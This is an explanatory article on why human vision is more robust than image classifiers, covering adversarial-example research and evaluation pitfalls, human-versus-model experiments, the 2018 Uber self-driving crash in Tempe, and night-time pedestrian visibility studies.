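# Why human and animal vision is more robust than machine vision, and whether brain-inspired networks and hardware could close the gap

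## What robustness means and how it is measured

A vision system is robust if it still gives the right answer when an image changes in a way that should not change the answer. For example, it should still recognize a dog in fog. People and other animals cope with fog, glare, shadow and half-hidden objects so easily that they rarely notice. Computer vision systems long coped much worse, and researchers have spent more than a decade asking what they lack that biological vision has, and whether engineers could copy it in software, cameras or chips.

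The machines discussed here are mostly image classifiers. A classifier is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, that turns a picture's pixel values into a score for each of a fixed set of categories. Training adjusts the weights until the correct category gets the top score for as many labelled example pictures as possible. This does not guarantee sensible answers on pictures unlike the examples. Classifiers trained on very large collections of web images have still become much more robust, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of them matched or beat the best human observers on heavily distorted photographs. That result covers only robustness to distortion, and a system can have one kind of robustness while almost entirely lacking another.

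### Three demands on a vision system

A corruption is damage to an image that isn't designed to mislead a particular viewer, such as noise, blur, fog or occlusion (something in front of the object). Researchers usually test robustness to corruption by damaging photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, at graded strengths and recording how fast accuracy falls. The best-known set of such pictures is ImageNet-C, from 2019.

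An out-of-distribution image is an image of a kind that the model did not meet in training, so the label depends on the model as much as on the picture. A blurred photograph is out-of-distribution for a network that has only seen clean ones. For a network trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures it is routine, because the web is full of blurred photographs. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that high scores on ImageNet-C still demonstrate generalisation: the models may simply have practised on the test. They built six deliberately strange distortions instead, one of which rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures in matching colours. A standard measure of the distance between image collections put the new pictures at about 70 from a large web dataset, against about 40 for ImageNet-C. (For people the term is slippery, since nobody has a list of everything an adult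 has ever looked at.)

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered such changes for image-recognition networks and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They took a correctly classified picture, chose a wrong category, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would switch the network's answer to that category. The search succeeded on every network they tried, and the changes were hard to see.

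They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Tolerance of noise is therefore poor evidence of tolerance of attack. Pictures computed to fool one network also misled others, so the failures were not peculiar to one training run. Error rates on these pictures ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

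### The attack condition and robust accuracy

Later work usually fixes the permitted size of the change in advance. Write x for the image, c* for its correct category, δ for the perturbation and p(c | x) for the probability that the network assigns to category c. In the notation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, an attack succeeds when

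$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \leq \varepsilon .$$

The first part means that the network's top category for the altered image is wrong. The second means that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour pictures in ten categories, is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift a value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Each shift is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) at once, moving each up or down independently.

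Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no successful δ exists. Nobody can check every δ by brute force. Even in whole steps, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of combinations can have nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run strong search algorithms and count the correctly classified images for which the search finds no successful δ. The search may have missed one for some of these images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

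Most of these searches follow the gradient, the direction in pixel space along which the network's error rises fastest. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeats a simple step:

$$\delta_{t} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta_{t-1},\,c^{*})\right)$$

Here L is the error (or "loss"), α is the step size, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

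Measured robustness depends on the details of the search for adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no manual tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

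AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though it too can overestimate a defence's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, includes an example from CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred categories. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to an already robust network appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack adapted to the operation then reduced this to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's score.

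### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training a model on images perturbed against it, so that its answers become stable. As a formula, it chooses the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

where f is the network, y the correct label and 𝔼 the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. At every round the attacker looks for the worst permitted version of each picture, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to classify that version correctly.

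In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step that includes a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunzel's tally of published defences in *VanillaBench* (2026) has a top score of 75.28%, for a network that uses MeanSparse. The last digits of that score are doubtful, because an adapted attack weakened MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first instead. Either way, the record is about three quarters, on tiny pictures that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly when nobody tampers with them.

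Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with conventionally trained ones of the same design. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the 30 robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The average gap on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points, but this figure is less reliable because Bunzel had to take the baseline from a related design for more than half of the networks.

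A score of three quarters is probably closer to what a person would score than to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that about 10% of all attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. At such low resolution, a change of eight steps per value can be enough to make a horse stop looking like a horse. Such an attack doesn't fit the definition of robustness, because it changes the right answer. The resulting ceiling of about 90% is rough because the human study was small, but a network that scored 100% on this test would be giving some images labels that people reject.

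### Gradient masking

Some defences score well because the attack used to test them cannot compute a useful direction. This apparent robustness, called gradient masking, vanishes under a better attack. Croce and Hein describe a published network whose output scores were so extreme that its gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, leaving projected gradient descent with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and the attack then measured much more accurately how fragile the network had always been.

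Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven depended on this effect. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training was among the two exceptions. They also list warning signs that a reader can look for in any robustness claim:

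- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

Randomness needs separate care. Suppose that a defence adds fresh noise each time it processes a picture. The gradient from a single run then describes a network that will not exist on the next run, and an attacker who follows it wanders. The remedy is to compute the gradient over many runs and average, which works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

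$$\nabla_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\nabla_{x} f(t(x))]$$

with t standing for one draw of the randomness. The accidents of each draw cancel, and what remains is a direction that works against the defence as it usually behaves. If an evaluator skips the averaging, a failed attack may show only that the evaluator had a noisy gradient. This matters a good deal for brain-inspired vision, because biological neurons are noisy and some networks that imitate them include noise on purpose.

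### Testing people against models

A fair comparison between people and models needs the same pictures, the same choices and some limit on how long people may think. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) describes such a comparison. Observers sat in a darkened room and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. A patch of patterned noise, called a mask, followed immediately to cut further processing short. The observers then had to choose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The models received the same pictures, and the researchers mapped each model's 1,000 ImageNet categories onto the same 16. The 90 observers completed 85,120 trials in total.

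The researchers added the mask because most of the networks pass information in one direction only, and they wanted to hold people to something similar. With the mask and the time limit, "human accuracy" in such an experiment means accuracy at a glance. Li and colleagues kept the 16-way choice but allowed 2.5 seconds of viewing, which gives people a better chance to work out what a picture shows.

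Accuracy alone can also hide a difference. Two observers may each miss one picture in ten and never miss the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to measure error consistency: how far two observers fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone predict. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

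where "agreement" means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Take two observers who are each correct on 90% of images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they in fact agree on 91%, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical successes and failures.

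*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of trials on which one would have to copy the other's result, answering independently on the rest, to produce the same level of agreement. In the example, that share is half.

The same paper gives two reasons not to take κ at face value. First, differences in accuracy limit how high κ can go. If one observer is right 90% of the time and another 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.29, however alike their errors are. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is zero. Second, κ is noisy. In simulations with 400 images, its 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 experiments. Klein and colleagues concluded that the general gap between people and machines was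 real, but that many published differences between models were not statistically significant.

A high κ also does not prove that two observers work in the same way, since different methods can produce the same mistakes. κ can also vary independently of accuracy. On a visual grouping task, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports κ of 0.54 to 0.59 between the strongest general-purpose AI models and a panel of people, higher than for an average pair of people. SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, was more accurate than people on that task, but its successes corresponded much less closely to how difficult people found each item.

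### From the eye to the cortex, and into hardware

In people and other primates, the retina turns light into electrical signals and emphasizes contrast and change over steady brightness. The signals travel through a relay in the middle of the brain to V1, the first cortical stage of vision, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the scene and many respond to edges at a particular angle. Further stages combine these responses into curves, textures and parts. Activity in the late stage, inferotemporal (IT) cortex, distinguishes objects even when they shift position or change size. The first signals arrive there about a tenth of a second after a picture appears. Dense connections also run from later stages to earlier ones. A brief presentation and a mask are meant to limit the contribution of these connections.

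Engineers borrow ideas from this pathway for hardware as well as software. Neuromorphic hardware means sensors or chips whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems, such as brief all-or-nothing pulses ("spikes") or memory located where the computing happens. In co-design, engineers choose the sensor, network and chip together instead of fitting a finished network to an existing chip.

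## Why people rarely mistake a pedestrian for a truck

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV running experimental software from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times. It had no separate label for trucks. The crash is unusually well documented, and the wrong labels explain only part of why it happened.

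### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a device that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking across from the left. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that looks into transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from the car's logs. They published the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

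| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and driving along the left lane |
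| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's previously detected positions. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object also had no usual goal, so the software predicted that it would stay still. Each relabelling therefore erased the best evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road.

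The software also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. It could still have predicted a crossing from her observed speed and direction, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB is slightly inconsistent about how much the crosswalk rule mattered. In one passage, it gives the missing crosswalk as a reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In its later analysis, it blames the missing crosswalk only for the bad path predictions and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The later analysis fits better with NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, which describes the software as labelling an object first and then assigning it a goal.

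The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause also gave the human operator time to take over, although the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Those limits capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds the car would have had even without the pause.

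The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, and from then on the woman was where drivers normally look. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her.

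### Errors of perception and errors of design

Radar detected the woman at about 350 feet (107 metres), while the car was still on the curve and even an attentive driver might not have been looking her way. Darkness was not a major obstacle, since lidar and radar send out their own signals. A faster sensor would have helped little, because the delay came from relabelling her and waiting.

The perception error was in the labels, which were wrong and kept changing. A person walking beside a bicycle in the middle of a road may have been an out-of-distribution case for the software, but the NTSB documents don't describe its training examples, so this is a guess. Nobody had tampered with the scene, so the crash is not evidence about adversarial perturbations.

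Most of the remaining problems came from Uber's design choices rather than from machine vision itself. A driver who sees something moving into their lane will slow down before knowing what it is. Uber's software chose its response according to how it had classified the object, and its record of the object's movement depended on that classification too. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. The situation was also foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks.

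Later testing suggests that machines of the time could have handled the situation. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the new version also got the label right, we can't tell from this result how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

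Volvo simulated how its braking system, had it not been disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a more persuasive physical test. It drove a standard car of the same model and year at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

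### Continuity, size and setting

People can name an object after seeing it for a fifth of a second, as observers did in the laboratory comparisons by Geirhos and colleagues. A driver usually has longer to look, and so gets information that no single still picture contains.

One such kind of information is that the thing in view is the same thing as a moment ago. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992), in *The reviewing of object files*, proposed that the visual system keeps a temporary record of each object it follows, based on where the object is and how it moves. The record can continue even when the object's name changes, as when onlookers take a shape in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but never doubt that they are watching one thing. In their experiments, people named a letter faster when it reappeared in the same moving frame than in a different one. Uber's software,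 by contrast, treated an object as new when it gave the object a new name. The experiments used letters on screens, so applying them to traffic is an inference, but it is hard to imagine a driver losing track of a woman's movement because she had first looked like a cyclist.

People also use size and setting. A shape that is as tall as a person at its apparent distance can't be a truck. But this habit can also make people miss things. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) found that people searching pictures for an object often missed it when it was far too large for its surroundings, sometimes while looking straight at it. Neural networks did not have this trouble, but they were more likely to mistake other objects for the target when those objects had the right shape but were the wrong size for the scene.

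Context helps people dismiss impossible interpretations, but it can also make them miss something real that doesn't fit. Uber's crosswalk rule was a crude use of context with the same weakness. But an attentive person can also use other evidence, including movement.

### The motion of a walking body

People can recognise a human gait from a few moving points of light on the joints. Researchers have used this to make pedestrians visible to drivers at night.

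In *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs*, Black, Brough and colleagues (2023) had 14 young drivers with normal vision drive laps of a closed, unlit road in Australia with dipped headlights. Two experimenters walked on the spot at the roadside in different outfits. Some outfits marked the moving joints with narrow strips of retroreflective material, which sends headlight beams back towards the driver. The drivers tapped a pad when they recognised a pedestrian. On a few laps a pedestrian was missing or stood somewhere else, so that drivers could not just wait for the usual place.

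Drivers recognised pedestrians wearing reflective strips on their joints from about 135 metres away on average, compared with about 74 metres for commercial sports clothing with some reflective patches, 54 metres for a fluorescent yellow top and 35 metres for black clothing. The amount of reflective material doesn't explain the difference. The sports clothing had about 45 square centimetres of it facing the car and the thinnest joint strips had about 39, yet drivers recognised the wearer of the strips from 50 metres further away.

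*Pedestrian Conspicuity at Night* separates the effect of movement more directly. Each reflective outfit had 304 square centimetres of reflective material. The response distance was 23.8 metres when the material was worn as a vest, not significantly different from the 30.6 metres for plain black clothing. When the material was spread over the joints, the distance was 63.2 metres if the pedestrian stood still and 113.5 metres if the pedestrian walked on the spot. The layout of a human body evidently helps even without movement, and movement adds another 50 metres. Markings on the ankles alone worked only when the pedestrian was walking.

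The benefit remains when other lights are in view. In *Seeing Pedestrians at Night*, Tyrrell, Wood and colleagues tested 12 younger and 12 older drivers with extra points of light along the road and found that these did not mask the moving figure.

These studies concern robustness to poor light, a form of corruption, and show one cue that people rely on. They did not test machines, but a vision system that processes video could in principle learn the same cue. The Tempe software could hardly have benefited from it, because it kept discarding the record of how the woman moved.

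### Which categories get confused

The claim that people rarely mistake a pedestrian for a truck rests more on everyday experience than on measurement. The large studies comparing how humans and machines confuse objects cover other pairs or report averages over many pairs.

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest such studies, with more than a million trials from 1,472 people and five macaque monkeys. In each trial, the viewer briefly saw one of 2,400 pictures, then chose which of two objects it showed. There were 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. The networks predicted quite well which pairs people and monkeys would find hard to tell apart, but failed to predict which individual pictures would be hard.

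On undamaged pictures, the networks of 2018 mixed up broadly the same pairs of categories as people did, which counts against the idea that machines confuse categories that no primate would. But the experimenters used still pictures and pasted each object onto an unrelated background, so people lacked much of the information they would use on a road, such as movement and setting.

Corrupted pictures reveal a difference in the direction of errors. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed about 83,000 human trials and the answers of several networks to the same distorted photographs, sorted into 16 categories. Direction matters for safety, since taking a pedestrian for a vehicle is a different mistake from taking a vehicle for a pedestrian. Write C<sub>ij</sub> for the share of pictures of category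 i that an observer assigns to category j. If a network calls 20% of trucks cars and 6% of cars trucks, the two shares differ by 0.14. The study summarises all 120 pairs of categories with two numbers:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } C_{ij} \neq C_{ji}}{120}, \qquad \text{strength} = \text{average of } |C_{ij}-C_{ji}| \text{ over those pairs}$$

Human breadth was 0.71, or about 85 pairs, and human strength was 0.042. For the networks, breadth was 0.54 and strength was 0.141. People made small one-sided errors across many pairs, while the networks had fewer lopsided pairs but a much larger imbalance in each. When images are distorted, a network typically gives the same few answers for many different things. The standard networks were about as accurate as people overall, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

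Training on distorted pictures reduced the strength of the imbalance to between 0.025 and 0.030, below the human figure, but its breadth stayed at 0.50 to 0.58. The networks became more accurate than people on these pictures, but their pattern of errors still differed from people's.

Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as one-sided if its two shares differed by more than rounding error, so a single stray key press could be enough. Some of the human breadth may therefore come from ordinary slips, though these don't explain the gap in strength as easily.

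*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, examines how errors build up as a picture loses information. In most families of network, errors built up more abruptly than in people, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of a picture to one another, were indistinguishable from people on this measure. The networks came from collections published in 2018 and 2021, so these results may not hold for the strongest current models.

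None of this evidence tests whether a pedestrian would be mistaken for a truck. The 16 categories in the distorted-picture experiments include truck, car and bicycle but not person. The experiments also require an answer on every trial, whereas a car's detector can fail by reporting nothing at all. In the Tempe crash, the software detected the pedestrian but mislabeled her. Comparing how often driving detectors mislabel people with how often they miss them would require counts from many road scenes. Missing a person is probably more dangerous, because even well-designed software can't brake for an object it has no record of.

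### How drivers fail

Drivers' errors with pedestrians are mostly failures to see them. Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005), in *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, tested ten younger and ten older drivers on a closed circuit. The drivers recognised only 5% of pedestrians dressed in black when using dipped headlights and facing glare. They recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective markers on the joints when there was no glare. Even without glare, older drivers using dipped headlights recognised pedestrians in black at an average distance of 0.0 metres, meaning they were generally level with the pedestrian before they responded, if they responded at all. Tyrrell, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *The conspicuity of pedestrians at night*, call drivers' visual limitations a leading contributor to night-time crashes involving pedestrians.

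These results qualify the favourable comparison with an attentive driver in Tempe. The woman wore a dark coat and jeans, and the road had street lights. When police repeated the scene four nights later, an officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 metres), but he was driving at 5 mph in a visibility test. On the unlit Australian road, drivers recognised a pedestrian in black at about 35 metres. Black and colleagues cite a stopping distance of about 45 metres for a car travelling at 60 km/h, so many attentive drivers would also have hit her on a road like that.

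Even in good light, drivers sometimes look towards another road user and fail to notice them, which crash researchers call "looked but failed to see". Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern (2018) reproduced the effect in *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles*. They asked people to judge photographs of traffic taken from a driver's position, then added an unexpected vehicle. People missed a clearly visible motorcycle about twice as often as a taxi, apparently because they were not prepared to see a motorcycle.

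Driverless cars now compare well with this standard. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated that crashes injuring pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crashes from reports that the company must file with the US road-safety regulator. The result is strong evidence against any general claim that machines can't be trusted to notice pedestrians, but much weaker evidence about machine vision, because Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and human drivers can be distracted by their phones. A car that relied on cameras alone could have a quite different record.

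## People and models on distorted images

Laboratory experiments isolate vision better than crash statistics do, because people and networks name the objects in the same pictures. In 2018 people did this much better than networks when the pictures were distorted, but by 2025 the best networks had matched or passed them. These experiments cover corruptions and other out-of-distribution images but don't measure resistance to adversarial perturbations.

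### The human lead in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. All three networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers altered pictures in twelve ways and collected 82,880 human trials. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

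People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation, uniform noise (a random amount added to each pixel) and three effects that jumble a picture's local structure. As the pictures got worse, the networks also increasingly favoured some categories over others. Under strong noise, one network called almost everything a bottle, while people still used all 16 categories about equally.

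The researchers also trained new networks on distorted pictures, in case the earlier ones had only lacked such training. A network trained on a single distortion beat people at that distortion by a wide margin, but the improvement hardly carried over to others. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network was close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on many distortions at once did not fix this. Networks trained on eight distortions that excluded one of these two kinds of noise scored 11 to 14% on the excluded kind. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

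The convolutional design could therefore cope with heavy noise, but only with the kinds it had been trained on. People had never seen many of these exact distortions either. The researchers give the example of someone at a carnival who can recognise what is behind a shower of confetti, even if they have never been in one before. It's hard to say how much a lifetime of rain, dirt and dusk had prepared the human observers.

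In *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, Zoccolan and colleagues (2009) trained rats to recognise objects that varied in size and viewpoint. The rats then recognised the objects in versions they had not seen before. The study tested changes of view rather than image corruption, so its results can't be compared directly with the network scores above. They do suggest that some kinds of visual generalisation don't require a large primate visual cortex.

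### Texture bias

A possible reason for the networks' fragility was that they recognised surfaces more than shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" pictures with software that repaints one image in the style of another. Observers had to click on the category they saw, and the instructions favoured neither answer. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

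$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where each N is the number of answers that match that cue. People's shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks in the main test ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22.1%.

The networks may have acquired this habit from training on ImageNet, where texture is nearly enough to do well. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers therefore repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects. The patch network scored only 10% on the repainted pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%. It also became more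 robust to every distortion tested except blur, on which it did worse than before, even though it had not been trained on any of the distortions.

That result suggested that human robustness comes from relying on shape, but later evidence weakened the link. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, adversarially trained networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all other models. Yet the more strongly a network was trained this way, the worse it coped with distortions not designed to fool it, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. Relying on shape evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption. The benefit of the repainted pictures may have come partly from their variety.

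The test is also imperfect. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which outlines from the "texture" picture remain visible, so the supposed texture cue also contains shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple check that erases the conflicting texture from the background but keeps it on the object. This raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had, without any change to the networks. The large difference between people and the networks of 2018 is probably real, but small differences between models on this score don't mean much.

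### Larger training sets

By 2021 there were many more kinds of network to test, and Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 human observers on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the sets. People were more accurate on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs. Texture is missing, smeared or misleading in all five, which suggests that the models still depended on it. However, the models did better than people on photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which also alters texture, so dependence on texture can't be the whole explanation.

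The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Standard ImageNet training uses about a million pictures, while the most robust models were trained on between 14 million and 940 million. Conventional convolutional networks trained on these larger sets beat a small vision transformer trained on a million. Learning without labels, which is arguably closer to how animals learn, brought almost no gain by itself. One group of label-free networks did better on noise and low contrast, but networks trained with labels on the same artificially varied pictures did just as well.

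Training on more data did not always make models' errors more like people's. On the five image sets where people were more accurate than the models, the more accurate models also had higher error consistency (κ) with people, but on the other twelve they did not. CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, came closest to people overall. To find out why, the researchers used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50, so better labels were probably not the reason. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did poorly on distorted images, so the method seems to help only with a suitable network design.

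The human scores again come from a brief glance. The researchers note that people might do better with more time, so the scores don't show that the models have overtaken human vision in general.

### Six unfamiliar distortions

Larger training sets also made ImageNet-C a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to images, each at five strengths. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of web images, for the names of these corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage.

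Their replacement, LAION-C, therefore uses six artificial distortions, again at five strengths. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials with a new set of 16 categories. They saw each image for longer than participants did in 2021 and could earn a cash bonus for doing well. The researchers also tested 58 vision models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, with the best person and the best model chosen separately for each distortion.

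| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small unrelated photographs replace its tiles | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Strips slide sideways and colours separate | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | Short coloured strokes replace all detail | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
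| Geometric Shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The top three rows are close to a tie. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six, with a score based on 300 pictures. Chance could move such a score by five or six percentage points. People did better than every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines. The gaps in the bottom three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

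Part of the models' lead on covered pictures may come from the background. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the scenery that is still visible. Guessing "boat" from a strip of water is reasonable in this test but would fail for a boat on a trailer, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the model can recognise the object itself.

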